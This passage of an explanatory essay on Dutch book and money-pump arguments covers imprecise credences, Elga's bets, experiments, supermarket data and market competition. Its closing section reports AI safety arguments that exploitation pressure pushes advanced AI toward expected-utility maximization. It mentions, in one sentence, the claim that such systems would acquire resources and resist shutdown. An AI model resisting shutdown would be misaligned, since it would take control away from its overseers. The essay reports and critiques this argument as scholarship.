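But suppose the agent has already bought the rain ticket. It values a no-rain ticket at $0.60, so it should pay $0.59 for one. However, the two tickets together guarantee a dollar, and the agent already values its rain ticket at $0.60. Seen that way, the no-rain ticket adds only $0.40, and the agent should refuse to pay $0.59. Ramsey thought that anyone who broke the laws of probability would have this problem, because their choices would depend on how someone presented the options.

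The bookmaker's plan works only if the agent values the tickets separately and adds up the results. Another blog post, *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), separates this assumption from the connection between credences and prices. According to the package principle, the price you ought to pay for two bets together is the sum of the prices you ought to pay for each. Hájek names Frederic Schick, who raised the foresight objection to money pumps, among its critics.

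A package of bets might be worth more or less than its parts for ordinary reasons. Hájek imagines someone who needs a bus ticket and could win part of the fare from each of two bets. Either prize alone is of little use, but the two together would get the person home. Placing one bet can also affect how likely another is to win. In another of his examples, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but he becomes less confident about her mood once he has bet on Labour, because she hates him betting on politics.

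The two rain tickets never both pay out, so their prizes can't be combined to cover a bus fare. But a risk-averse person might pay only $0.40 for either ticket alone and nearly $1 for both, because one of them is certain to pay out. Her prices would then reflect her attitude to risk as well as her beliefs about rain. Philosophers usually exclude such cases by assuming that the agent values money linearly, so that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last.

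This doesn't exclude Hájek's other kind of case, in which placing one bet affects the chance of winning another. One could consider only bets without such effects, but he points out that some people's credences might break the laws of probability only for propositions where the effects occur. A Dutch book limited to the remaining bets would not reveal their incoherence.

Foresight matters more when the bets come at different times, as they do in arguments about how to revise credences after learning something. Hájek reports that in 1992 Patrick Maher developed an argument of Isaac Levi's by analysing the whole series of bets as a game. Brian Skyrms replied that the bookmaker could still arrange for the agent to lose. Maher answered that accepting a sure loss is irrational only if a better act was available. This answer is close to Levi's defence of the candidate in the dean's office, who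 couldn't choose at any one time to refuse all the later offers.

### Separate prices

In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed that an agent could have two prices for the same ticket, the highest at which it would buy and the lowest at which it would sell. Peter Williams later had the same idea independently, and Peter Walley developed it into a general theory in a 1991 book. Miranda summarises the theory in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*. The highest buying price is called the "lower prevision" and the lowest selling price is called the "upper prevision". For tickets that pay $1, these prices are the agent's lower and upper probabilities. If the two prices are equal, the agent has the kind of fair price de Finetti required.

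Wheeler gives the example of someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a €1 ticket and sell it for 70 cents or more. At prices in between, she isn't obliged to buy, sell or abstain.

This freedom can come from a gap in her preferences. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) defines lower and upper probabilities by comparing a prize won if an event occurs with a known chance of winning the same prize. If someone finds winning the prize if it rains at least as good as a 30% chance of winning it, her probability of rain is at least 0.3. If her range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, she may be unable to rank the rain ticket against 50 cents. Lowering the price by a cent may not settle her choice, just as $20 didn't settle the clarinettist's choice between law and the orchestra.

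She can still lose money if her buying prices are too high. Suppose each bet *f* pays an amount *f*(ω) in outcome ω, and P(*f*) is her highest buying price. Her prices avoid a sure loss if every finite list of these bets, with repeats allowed, satisfies

sup over ω of Σ [*f*ᵢ(ω) − P(*f*ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Her highest buying prices pass the test if no collection of bets bought at those prices guarantees her a loss. Prices of $0.40 for each of the two rain tickets pass, but prices of $0.60 each fail.

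The formula can also cover selling, because selling a bet amounts to buying the opposite bet. If she sells the rain ticket for $0.60, she gains $0.60 if it stays dry and loses $0.40 if it rains, just as she would if she bought the no-rain ticket for $0.40. So if she will pay $0.40 for either ticket, she should also be willing to sell either one for $0.60. Between those prices she may decline to trade.

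Miranda gives an example in which declining to sell bets is no protection, because the bettor loses by buying alone. Jack, a contestant on a television show, will draw a coloured ball from an urn. One bet pays him €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. Jack pays €5,000 for the first bet and €5,500 for the second. He has spent €10,500, but the two bets together pay at most €10,000, so he loses money whichever colour he draws.

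An agent can avoid every Dutch book by making the gap between their buying and selling prices as wide as possible. Hájek notes that someone who would never pay anything for a ticket that pays $1 if a bet wins, and would never sell one for less than $1, can't lose money to anyone. Someone with no interest in betting might behave the same way.

### When someone has to choose a side

Seamus Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, identifies the premise that rules out a gap between buying and selling prices, and calls it Complementarity. For any proposition and any price, the agent must find buying the ticket at least as good as selling it, or vice versa. This is weaker than requiring complete preferences, because it applies only to the two sides of the same bet. But Bradley thinks it is too strong when the evidence is ambiguous.

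His example is an urn of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. A very cautious person might refuse to pay even $0.10 for a $1 ticket on yellow, or for one on blue, since there might be no marbles of that colour. Complementarity would then require her to pay $0.90 for a $1 ticket against each of these two colours. She will also pay $0.60 for a $1 ticket against red, since 70 of the marbles aren't red. The three tickets cost her $2.40. Whichever colour comes up, two of them pay $1 each, so she loses $0.40.

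She avoids this loss by refusing to take either side of the bets on yellow and blue. Bradley justifies her refusal with a distinction from James Joyce between the balance of evidence and its weight. If she refused to bet on yellow because she had good evidence that it was unlikely, it would make sense for her to bet against it. But she refuses because she has little evidence either way, so her refusal gives her no reason to bet against it.

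One could object that if someone were forced to choose a side of a bet, her prices would have to obey the laws of probability or she would be open to a Dutch book. Bradley agrees, but doesn't think these forced choices would show what she believes. He imagines forcing someone to bet at prices of only $0 or $1. To avoid a Dutch book, that person would have to bet as though certain about everything, but we wouldn't conclude that they really were.

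Bradley keeps the other premises of the argument, including a version of the package principle, and proves that the bettor's highest buying prices must still behave like lower probabilities. For example, if two events can't both happen, her highest price for a ticket that pays if either happens must be at least the sum of her highest prices for the two separate tickets.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that this freedom to refuse bets is incompatible with perfect rationality. He begins with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, so many philosophers would allow an imprecise credence, such as anything from 10% to 80%.

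Suppose Sally has that credence in rain tomorrow. She cares only about money and values it linearly. Elga offers her Bet A and then, whether or not she accepts it, Bet B. She knows in advance that she will be offered both bets and that she will learn nothing about the weather in between.

| Bets accepted | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Loses $10 | Gains $15 |
| B only | Gains $15 | Loses $10 |
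| Both | Gains $5 | Gains $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

These bets work like the rain tickets, but on a larger scale. Each is equivalent to paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25, or 40 cents per dollar of prize money. Someone who buys both pays $20 and is certain to receive $25.

If Sally had a single credence *x* in rain, the expected value of A would be 15 − 25*x* dollars, and the expected value of B would be 25*x* − 10. She would accept A if *x* were below 0.6 and B if *x* were above 0.4. At least one of these conditions always holds, so she couldn't refuse both bets. But if her credence is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If she may refuse a bet whenever some probability in her range gives it a negative expected value, she may refuse both.

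If Sally refuses both bets, nobody exploits her. She keeps what she brought, but she could have had $5 more. Similarly, the clarinettist started with A− and kept it, although two trades would have given her A. Wheeler accepts that an agent with two prices may therefore pass up a sure gain, though she must avoid a sure loss. Elga thinks a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets.

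He then asks what rule could require this of Sally while still allowing her to refuse B if it were the only bet. She could use the midpoint of her range, 45%, to evaluate every bet. She would then accept both bets, but she would also have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is odd if her evidence is too thin to give her an exact credence.

Refusing A might instead narrow her credence to between 60% and 80%, so that she has to accept B. But the same rule would make her more confident of rain whenever she put on a poncho instead of a suede jacket, even though her choice of clothes gave her no evidence about the weather.

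Sally might instead plan to accept B if she refuses A, or follow a rule against refusing both. Elga objects that she could refuse B if it were the only bet on offer. Refusing A changes neither her beliefs about rain nor the money at stake in B, so he concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B after refusing A but not when B is offered alone. Decision-tree separability raised the same difficulty for the clarinettist's rules. Like the clarinettist, Sally could follow the plan as a policy even if rationality didn't require it.

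### Replies to Elga

Levi accepted that a rational person could refuse both bets. He saw no obligation to use the same probability in two different decisions. Elga finds this implausible but says he has no further argument against it, and asks readers to picture someone refusing both.

A different reply is that Sally can look ahead. Suppose she judges each option by its worst expected value across all her probabilities, and chooses the one whose worst value is highest. This rule is called maximin. If someone offers her A or B alone, she refuses. But when she knows that both are coming, she can work out what she would do about B:

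| Her answer to A | Worst expected value if she accepts B | Worst expected value if she refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted A | $5 | −$5 |
| She refused A | −$7.50 | $0 |

She accepts both bets, because accepting A will lead her to accept B and gain $5, whereas refusing A will lead her to refuse B and gain nothing. If she had refused A, she would use maximin to evaluate B as if it were the only bet, so this reply doesn't conflict with Elga's point about the two cases.

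Mahtani (2016, *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*) credits versions of this reply to Teddy Seidenfeld; Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich; Bradley and Steele (2014, *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*); and Chandler (*Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*). Elga (2012, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*) concedes that maximin escapes his original argument, but notes that it has surprising consequences elsewhere, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

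Mahtani points out that Sally can look ahead in this way only if her rule determines her answer to B. If the rule allows her either to accept or to refuse B, she can't use it to predict what she will do. Mahtani also argues that people with imprecise credences will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, which would undermine the reply even for rules like maximin.

Gustafsson's general rule of caution removes the need for an exact prediction. If Sally accepts A, she might end up with A alone or with $5. If she refuses it, she might end up with B alone or with nothing. She prefers $5 to nothing, and she doesn't prefer either result of refusing A to either result of accepting it, so the rule forbids her to refuse A. She may then accept or refuse B, but she can't end up with neither bet. The rule would therefore keep Sally from missing a profit, but it also made the clarinettist pay $20, and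 someone who rejected it in that case can't easily rely on it here.

Joyce also replied to Elga in 2010, and *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* suggests that defenders of incomplete preferences might be able to use his responses. Joyce treats an imprecise state of belief as a family of probability functions that the evidence doesn't exclude. The range from 10% to 80% only summarizes Sally's family of functions. It leaves out that any function in the family that gives a low probability to rain gives a high probability to no rain.

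This matters for Elga's bets because every function in the family values A and B together at exactly $5. Seamus Bradley makes a similar point about his urn. Someone might be unwilling to pay $0.10 for a ticket on yellow or on blue, but she can still accept a package of both tickets plus a $0.30 ticket on red. The package costs $0.50 and always pays $1, so it's better than not betting, whatever the urn contains.

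If Elga offered both bets at once, Sally could accept them together without settling on an exact credence. When he offers them one at a time, accepting A secures the $5 only if she also accepts B. She can see that the pair is a good deal, but she still needs a plan or a decision rule to get both bets.

Broome's account of vagueness fits Sally's refusal of both bets as well as it fits the clarinettist's two swaps. For every exact probability of rain, accepting at least one of the bets has a higher expected value than refusing it, so Sally has definitely made a mistake, though neither refusal is definitely the mistake. The account doesn't tell her which bet to accept.

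### What a Dutch book reveals

The agent with credences of 0.6 shows what Lewis meant by contradictory opinions about a single transaction. It values the tickets at $1.20 in total when it considers them separately, but together they are certain to pay $1. It would still have this conflict if it refused every bet. In the passage Levy quotes, Lewis applies the same diagnosis to bets at different times.

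Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agrees that the danger of losing money isn't the point, but he places the defect in the agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. He imagines an agent with beliefs but no preferences, and argues that something would be wrong with it if it were more confident of rain than of "rain or snow". In his view, a credence "sanctions as fair" the corresponding odds. A credence of two thirds sanctions odds of 2:1, other things being equal, whether or not the person would bet at those odds. If reasoning alone shows that the odds sanctioned by a set of credences would guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the credences. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), Christensen treats defects in preferences as a way of diagnosing defects in belief.

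Hájek reports an objection from Susan Vineberg, who finds "sanctioning as fair" too vague and argues that attempts to make it precise bring preferences back in. A critic can also reject the package principle by saying that the no-rain ticket is worth $0.60 alone and $0.40 to someone who holds the rain ticket, so the agent isn't giving two values to the same thing. This answer is reasonable if the bets affect each other, but harder to accept when the agent cares only about money, values it linearly, and knows that neither ticket affects the weather.

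On this reading, nobody has to sell a ticket or even be willing to. But the argument against credences of 0.4 and 0.4 still assumes that each ticket has a single fair value. If that value is $0.40, the pair is worth both $0.80 and $1, which is a contradiction. An agent who would merely pay at most $0.40 for either ticket alone can consistently pay up to $1 for the pair. Christensen's idea of a fair bet includes the assumption of a single fair value, because he thinks his 0.75 credence that he will have sausages for dinner makes him equally willing to bet on either side at the corresponding odds.

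Separate prices can be inconsistent even when they don't lead to a loss. Suppose someone will pay $0.40 for a rain ticket but won't sell a no-rain ticket for less than $0.70. If she sold the no-rain ticket for $0.60, she would gain $0.60 in the rain and lose $0.40 in dry weather, exactly as she would by buying the rain ticket for $0.40. She therefore accepts and refuses the same results depending on how they are described, which Walley's theory forbids through a further requirement, coherence. So Lewis's diagnosis can apply to an agent with two prices, but it doesn't show that the two prices must be the same.

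Suppose someone thinks that the evidence about the stranger's bag doesn't determine a single fair price for a toothpaste ticket. She can therefore accept much of what Lewis and Christensen say, and will reject only a Dutch book that assumes such a price at the start. Elga's bets are a more serious challenge for her, because he asks her only to agree that it's irrational to refuse both bets when accepting both would guarantee her $5.

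## Whether people and markets meet money pumps

Few people will ever meet a dean or a recruiter who has designed a series of offers around their preferences. Richard Pettigrew, who wrote *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), objects to money-pump arguments on this ground. As Gustafsson reports the objection, an agent may think it unlikely to ever face such an exploiter. How much this matters depends on whether the argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational or that they are costly.

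### Irrational or costly

Gustafsson answers with the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, under which preferences that could be money-pumped in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. He compares the rational luck this rules out to the moral luck that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed. If two people drive equally carelessly and only one hits a pedestrian, many of us hesitate to call the other a better person. Likewise, if two candidates have the same cyclic preferences and only one meets the dean, Gustafsson would call both irrational.

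Being forced to violate a requirement of rationality is different from losing money. If a donor gave $1,000 to anyone with cyclic preferences, the candidate's preferences would make her richer than her colleague, but the upfront pump would still work on her. Derek Parfit objected that cyclic preferences can have good effects, and John Halstead argued that bad practical results needn't be a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson replies that neither point affects his argument, because he doesn't claim that orderly preferences are useful.

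If he did claim this, Pettigrew's objection would be hard to answer. If the candidate thinks there is a one in ten thousand chance that a dean will ever take $20 from her in this way, her expected loss is a fifth of a cent. That gives her little reason to reconsider how much she values academic rank.

Preferential Invulnerability also makes any mistake about what rationality requires much more serious. Suppose the Maximization Rule were a requirement of rationality. Someone who prefers more money to less cannot satisfy it when offered any sum they name, so Preferential Invulnerability would imply that this preference is irrational even for people who never receive such an offer. Gustafsson avoids this result by relying on the Principle of Unexploitability instead. Still, the example suggests that a far-fetched situation can count against a supposed requirement as easily as against someone's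 preferences.

The pump does have to be possible, and Gustafsson considers a case in which it might not be. Many people have cyclic preferences about populations. They prefer a large population with excellent lives (A) to one that contains the same people and many more, all with lives barely worth living (Z). They prefer Z to A+, in which the original people have excellent lives and the extra people have lives slightly worse than those in Z, because Z contains more well-being overall. But they prefer A+ to A, since it only adds lives worth living. An upfront pump would have to offer Z and A+ at different steps, so the extra people would come into existence through different chains of events. Some philosophers might say that a person could have come into existence only through the chain of events that actually produced them. The extra people in Z and A+ would then be different people, and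 the pump couldn't offer the outcomes these preferences concern. Gustafsson finds this view of origins about as plausible as the claim that each of us could die in only one way.

### When keeping is not free

The dean's candidate can refuse all his offers and still have contract A, but few things people own are so durable. Gustafsson reports that Sven Ove Hansson, whose 1993 paper on money pumps refers in its title to "the demons of real life", wanted to allow agents to revise their preferences and suggested that new options might cause them to do so. Gustafsson replies that no new options arise in his own decision problems, because the agent knows every offer in advance. Outside such problems, though, offers often come as a surprise. A candidate who starts to want job C only when the dean mentions it may have changed her mind, which is different from having cyclic preferences.

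Holdings can also change while their owner is deciding. Suppose Jones, the ice-cream customer, has a pint of vanilla that will be half melted by evening. She can refuse every offer, but then she ends up with soft vanilla. The Principle of Unexploitability still applies, because it compares the result of a plan with what the agent would have had by walking away, even if that differs from what she started with. If Jones ends the day with soft vanilla and a dollar less, she has paid for something she could have had for free. If she pays the dollar and ends up with firm chocolate, she may have made a sensible trade.

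Deadlines and rivals often work in the same way. If contract A lapses on Friday unless the candidate signs it, she can still keep it by signing. A grocer can hold his prices when the shop across the street cuts its own, though he may lose customers. A fishmonger can refuse the last low bid of the day, but her fish will be worth nothing by morning, so selling cheaply is no sign of irrationality.

Compulsory exchange is different. A chess player must move when it is her turn, even if every move makes her position worse and she would gladly pass. Suppose, similarly, that the university makes its staff change jobs every year. Each person must choose between the two jobs they don't currently have and pay $20 for the paperwork. The candidate and her orderly colleague both start in job A:

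| Year | The candidate moves to | Her colleague moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, which she prefers to C | B, which he prefers to C |
| 2 | C, which she prefers to A | A, which he prefers to C |
| 3 | A, which she prefers to B | B, which he prefers to C |

After three years, the candidate is back in job A and $60 poorer, as in Gustafsson's story about the dean. Her colleague has also paid $60, including $40 over the first two years to get back to where he started. Neither could have kept A or followed a rule of keeping what they hold. An observer who looked only at their bank accounts couldn't tell whose preferences were cyclic.

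### Trading against people in experiments

Many people make choices that no single ranking explains. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which only about 26% of subjects behaved throughout 75 decisions as if they had a stable, complete and transitive ranking of seven lotteries. More than half of these subjects met that standard only because the analysis allowed for indifference, since someone who is indifferent between options might choose differently from the same menu on different occasions.

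Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a smaller chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Psychologists call this inconsistency preference reversal. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first reported it in 1968.

Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview in which Lichtenstein tried to money-pump a student whose choices between two bets contradicted the values he put on them. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise a loss of 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise a loss of 100. The bets have almost the same average value, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student had chosen B all three times, but he valued A at 550 points and B at 400.

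Lichtenstein offered the participant three trades, one after another. He bought bet A from her for 550 points, swapped it for bet B, and sold B back to her for 401, which left him with no bet and 149 fewer points than he started with. He could have refused any of the trades, but he didn't know what was coming, so the first round doesn't meet the condition that the agent must know the whole series of offers.

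Before the last trade, he noticed that he was losing money, but he made the trade anyway. This was correct by his own valuations, because he held a bet worth 400 points to him, someone was offering 401, and he could no longer undo the first payment. Rather than simply start again, he laughed, asked how many times they were going to do this, and said he saw her point.

He saw the point but kept his preferences. Lichtenstein told him that to be consistent he would have to value A at 399 points or less. He replied that doing so would be "just to make myself look rational", because A was worth more than that to him. He also couldn't honestly say that he would be happier with A than with B. He might have behaved differently with his own money at stake, but the interview shows that a person can learn to stop trading without giving up the preferences that made the trades attractive.

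Experimental economists also studied whether such losses would make people consistent. An early example is *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985), where arbitrage means profiting from inconsistent prices. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) compelled subjects with inconsistent choices and prices to make a cycle of losing trades, a procedure described in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007). Subjects quickly learned to give answers that no one could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets.

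These subjects were in much the same position as someone in de Finetti's procedure, who sets a price and must then trade at it. They could avoid losses by giving consistent answers, but if their answers were inconsistent, they couldn't refuse the trades that followed. The experiment therefore shows that people correct their answers when they have to trade on them, but not how much they would have lost if they had been free to decline.

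Loomes and colleagues also describe two later studies of what people learn from money pumps. In 2003, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that being pumped also made subjects more consistent about purely hypothetical bets, including bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They became more consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier bet. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren got similar results by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. In both real and hypothetical versions, subjects also put lower prices on other long-shot lotteries afterwards. They may have learned what those bets were worth to them, or they may just have become wary of long shots.

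Loomes and colleagues note that people usually meet open money pumping only in confidence tricks. They suggest that people are probably protected by simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by email, rather than by consistent preferences. If so, people avoid money pumps mainly by declining to trade, and they do so before they have heard the terms. Someone who posted the question *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* online had thought about it on and off for a few months without finding an example that fit.

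### What people learn from ordinary markets

Even without an exploiter, a market could still make people more consistent if their mistakes lose them money. Suppose someone bids $12 for a mug worth $8 to her. If she wins it for $10, she loses $2 and has a reason to bid less next time. But if she wins it for $7, or someone else outbids her, her mistake costs her nothing and she has no reason to correct it. So many people's mistakes may persist even in a market that works well. Loomes and colleagues tested whether repeated markets without money pumping made people more consistent. They found that the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversal did not.

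They designed the experiment to rule out another explanation for such changes, that people may simply move their bids towards the prices they see. They cite an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler with repeated ten-person auctions for coffee mugs. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered their asking prices. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it, buyers lowered their bids and sellers raised their asking prices. It is hard to explain these opposite movements as people gradually discovering what a mug was worth to them.

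### A money pump at the supermarket

Economists have also used grocery records to calculate how much money someone could in theory extract from ordinary shoppers. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) give an example with two goods, here called coffee and sugar. In the first month, coffee costs $1 a bag and sugar $2, and a shopper buys one bag of coffee and two of sugar. In the second month, the prices are swapped, and she buys two bags of coffee and one of sugar.

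| Month | One coffee and two sugars | Two coffees and one sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 (she buys this) | $4 |
| 2 | $4 | $5 (she buys this) |

Each month she could have bought the other basket and had a dollar left over. If we infer her preferences from her purchases, she prefers each basket to the other. This violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which roughly says that such inferred preferences must not form a cycle.

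A trader who already has the first basket in stock could sell it to the shopper for $5 in month 1 and buy the second basket for $4. In month 2 she could sell the second basket to the shopper for $5 and buy the first for $4. She would have made $2 and have her original stock back. The shopper would have spent $10 in all, so the shopper's money pump index is $2/$10, or 20%.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced this index and applied it to the food purchases of 494 households in an American city from 1991 to 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once. Among those 396, the index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of a typical $213 a month. It was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

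No trader took $12.80 from these households. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character". She would need to know in advance what each household was going to buy, and to store food, including eggs and ice cream, between periods. If she existed, the household would get the same food from her at the same prices it paid the shop, so dealing with her would leave it no worse off and refusing would save it nothing. Lanier and colleagues explain that the index corresponds to money the shopper could have saved by buying the same baskets in a different order.

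Some violations may also come from errors in the data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers sometimes paid less, mostly because they had coupons. When the researchers allowed for errors about as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that all the households were rational. Their test is deliberately cautious about rejecting it. But even with errors a fifth as large, they could reject it for only about 5% of the index values.

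The number of violations is also hard to interpret. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets among the goods at random, only three or four out of 494 violated GARP. Real shoppers violated it about a hundred times as often, although they presumably put more thought into their choices. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor model of irrationality, since it can closely resemble rational choice.

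### Better estimates of the index

A household may have several overlapping cycles, each with its own index. For example, *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) describes a shopper who makes three purchases costing $11, $9 and $15. Her choices contain three cycles, with indexes of 25%, 12.5% and 20%, which average about 19%. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles to check, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of up to four purchases.

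In a 2013 comment, also titled *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, Smeulders and colleagues proved that calculating the exact average is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large set of data. They proposed using each household's smallest and largest index instead, because a computer can find these quickly. Kader estimates the average over cycles of every length by putting the purchases in random order many times, taking a set of cycles from each ordering, and correcting for the fact that short cycles come up more often. Kader reports these results for the 396 households:

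| Measure for each household | Average household | Highest household |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest index | 3.4% | 27.8% |
| Average, cycles of up to four purchases | 6.1% | 27.8% |
| Average, cycles of any length (estimated) | 6.1% | 27.8% |
| Largest index | 9.4% | 40.1% |

Echenique and colleagues therefore lost almost nothing by leaving out the longer cycles. The choice between the average and the largest index matters more, because an exploiter who could choose the cycle would presumably choose the most profitable one.

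Lanier and colleagues measure the most that a trader could make from all of a shopper's purchases combined. They prove that this equals the smallest amount the shopper could have overspent, whichever utility function from a broad class we use to explain her choices. They also show that, in the long run, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can make as much per period as one who foresees every purchase.

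This total also counts purchases that don't violate GARP. Suppose someone buys ten bags of coffee for a party when coffee costs $2 a bag, and one bag the next month when it costs $1. She spends $21. If she had bought one bag at $2 and ten at $1, she would have spent $12, so by this measure a trader could make $9. But coffee is the only good she buys, and her purchases don't violate GARP. She needed more coffee in the month of the party. The measure treats her as inefficient because it assumes that the values of coffee and of a dollar stay the same from month to month.

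### Whether competition protects people

If real exploiters did appear, they might have to compete with each other. Gustafsson discusses a suggestion by Etchart that competition would bring down the price that exploiters charge. He replies that each exploiter would make less, but their victims would still lose money. (Etchart also suggests that most people wouldn't exploit others, because they are inconsistent themselves and wouldn't like to be treated that way. Gustafsson answers that not everyone lives by the golden rule.)

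*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) shows that competition can do more than this for people whose preferences change over time. Suppose a man has set aside two litres of beer for Friday and one for Saturday. On Thursday he judges a division by multiplying the two amounts, so he would like to split the beer evenly. By Friday he cares more about that day, so he multiplies Friday's amount by the square root of Saturday's. He doesn't foresee this change. The table shows what happens if he can trade with only one publican, and if several publicans compete until they exchange Friday's beer for Saturday's litre for litre.

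| | One publican | Competing publicans |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 on Friday, 1 on Saturday | 2 on Friday, 1 on Saturday |
| After Thursday's trade | 1.42 and 1.42 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| After Friday's trade | 1.79 and 0.90 | 2 and 1 |

Each trade with the single publican looks like a slight improvement to the customer at the time, but he ends up with less beer on both days. With competing publicans, he always has three litres in total, so he returns to where he started and can't end up with less on both days. Laibson and Yariv prove more generally that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, even if they are wrong about their own future behaviour.

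Their result assumes that a person's preferences can be separated into a value for each period, which rules out the candidate's cycle among three jobs. But competition could limit her losses too. If competing deans charged nothing for a swap, she could keep cycling through the jobs without getting any poorer. If they charged only the cost of the paperwork, she would pay that cost every time, while her colleague would keep A and pay nothing.

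Transaction costs also matter for the beer drinker. If each publican charges a small fee, he pays twice and ends up with the beer he started with. He would avoid this if he could predict on Thursday what he would want on Friday, because he would see that the two trades cancel out. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) similarly conclude that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. Foresight would also protect the drinker from the single publican, since on Thursday he would rather keep his original 2 litres and 1 litre than end up with 1.79 and 0.90.

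Competition offers less protection against other mistakes. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who ask one previous buyer how a lottery turned out and buy a ticket if it went well. Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in ten of paying $5. It is worth 50 cents on average, but one person in ten will happen to ask a winner and buy it. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, find that firms may keep hiding information from short-sighted customers even when competition is intense and advertising costs nothing.

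These customers can refuse to buy, and they may lose more than the candidate would. But someone who buys a cheap printer without thinking about the price of ink doesn't know the whole series of payments in advance. He can lose money even if nothing is wrong with his preferences, like a candidate whose dean keeps the last offer secret.

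## Whether AI systems meet exchanges they cannot decline

Some AI safety researchers have used money pumps to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. Gustafsson calls exploitable preferences irrational whether or not anyone ever exploits them, but the prediction also requires a process that changes or removes systems with such preferences.

### From exploitation to expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He claimed that any agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility is vulnerable to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His simplest example was a circular preference. Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument. Those who accept it often add that an expected-utility maximizer would tend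 to acquire resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

However, an exploitable system won't necessarily change its preferences. *AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. A system might keep its preferences and lose a little money now and then, like the student whom Lichtenstein money-pumped.

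Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, sets out two premises that the argument needs:

1. For each axiom of expected utility theory, there is an argument that agents who violate it are exploitable.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable.

The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when both carry the same chance of giving you C instead. Continuity requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you would trade B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, but not when C is too likely.

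Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C, but would never trade B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it also prefers A less a penny to B, it will pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of C and get A for certain. The system gets something for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though the payment may seem excessive. A designer might want this attitude in a system meant to prevent some infinitely bad outcome.

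The problem with continuity is fairly easy to repair. Bales suggests dropping the axiom, since there are formal models of agents without it, or keeping it as a simplifying assumption. He accepts that there are exploitation arguments for the other three axioms. But the argument for completeness depends on Gustafsson's rule of caution, and a system that follows Thornley's rule can keep its preferential gaps without losing money.

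### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The case for the second premise is that developers work hard to make systems capable, drop the less capable ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If exploitability makes a system less capable, this process should eliminate it.

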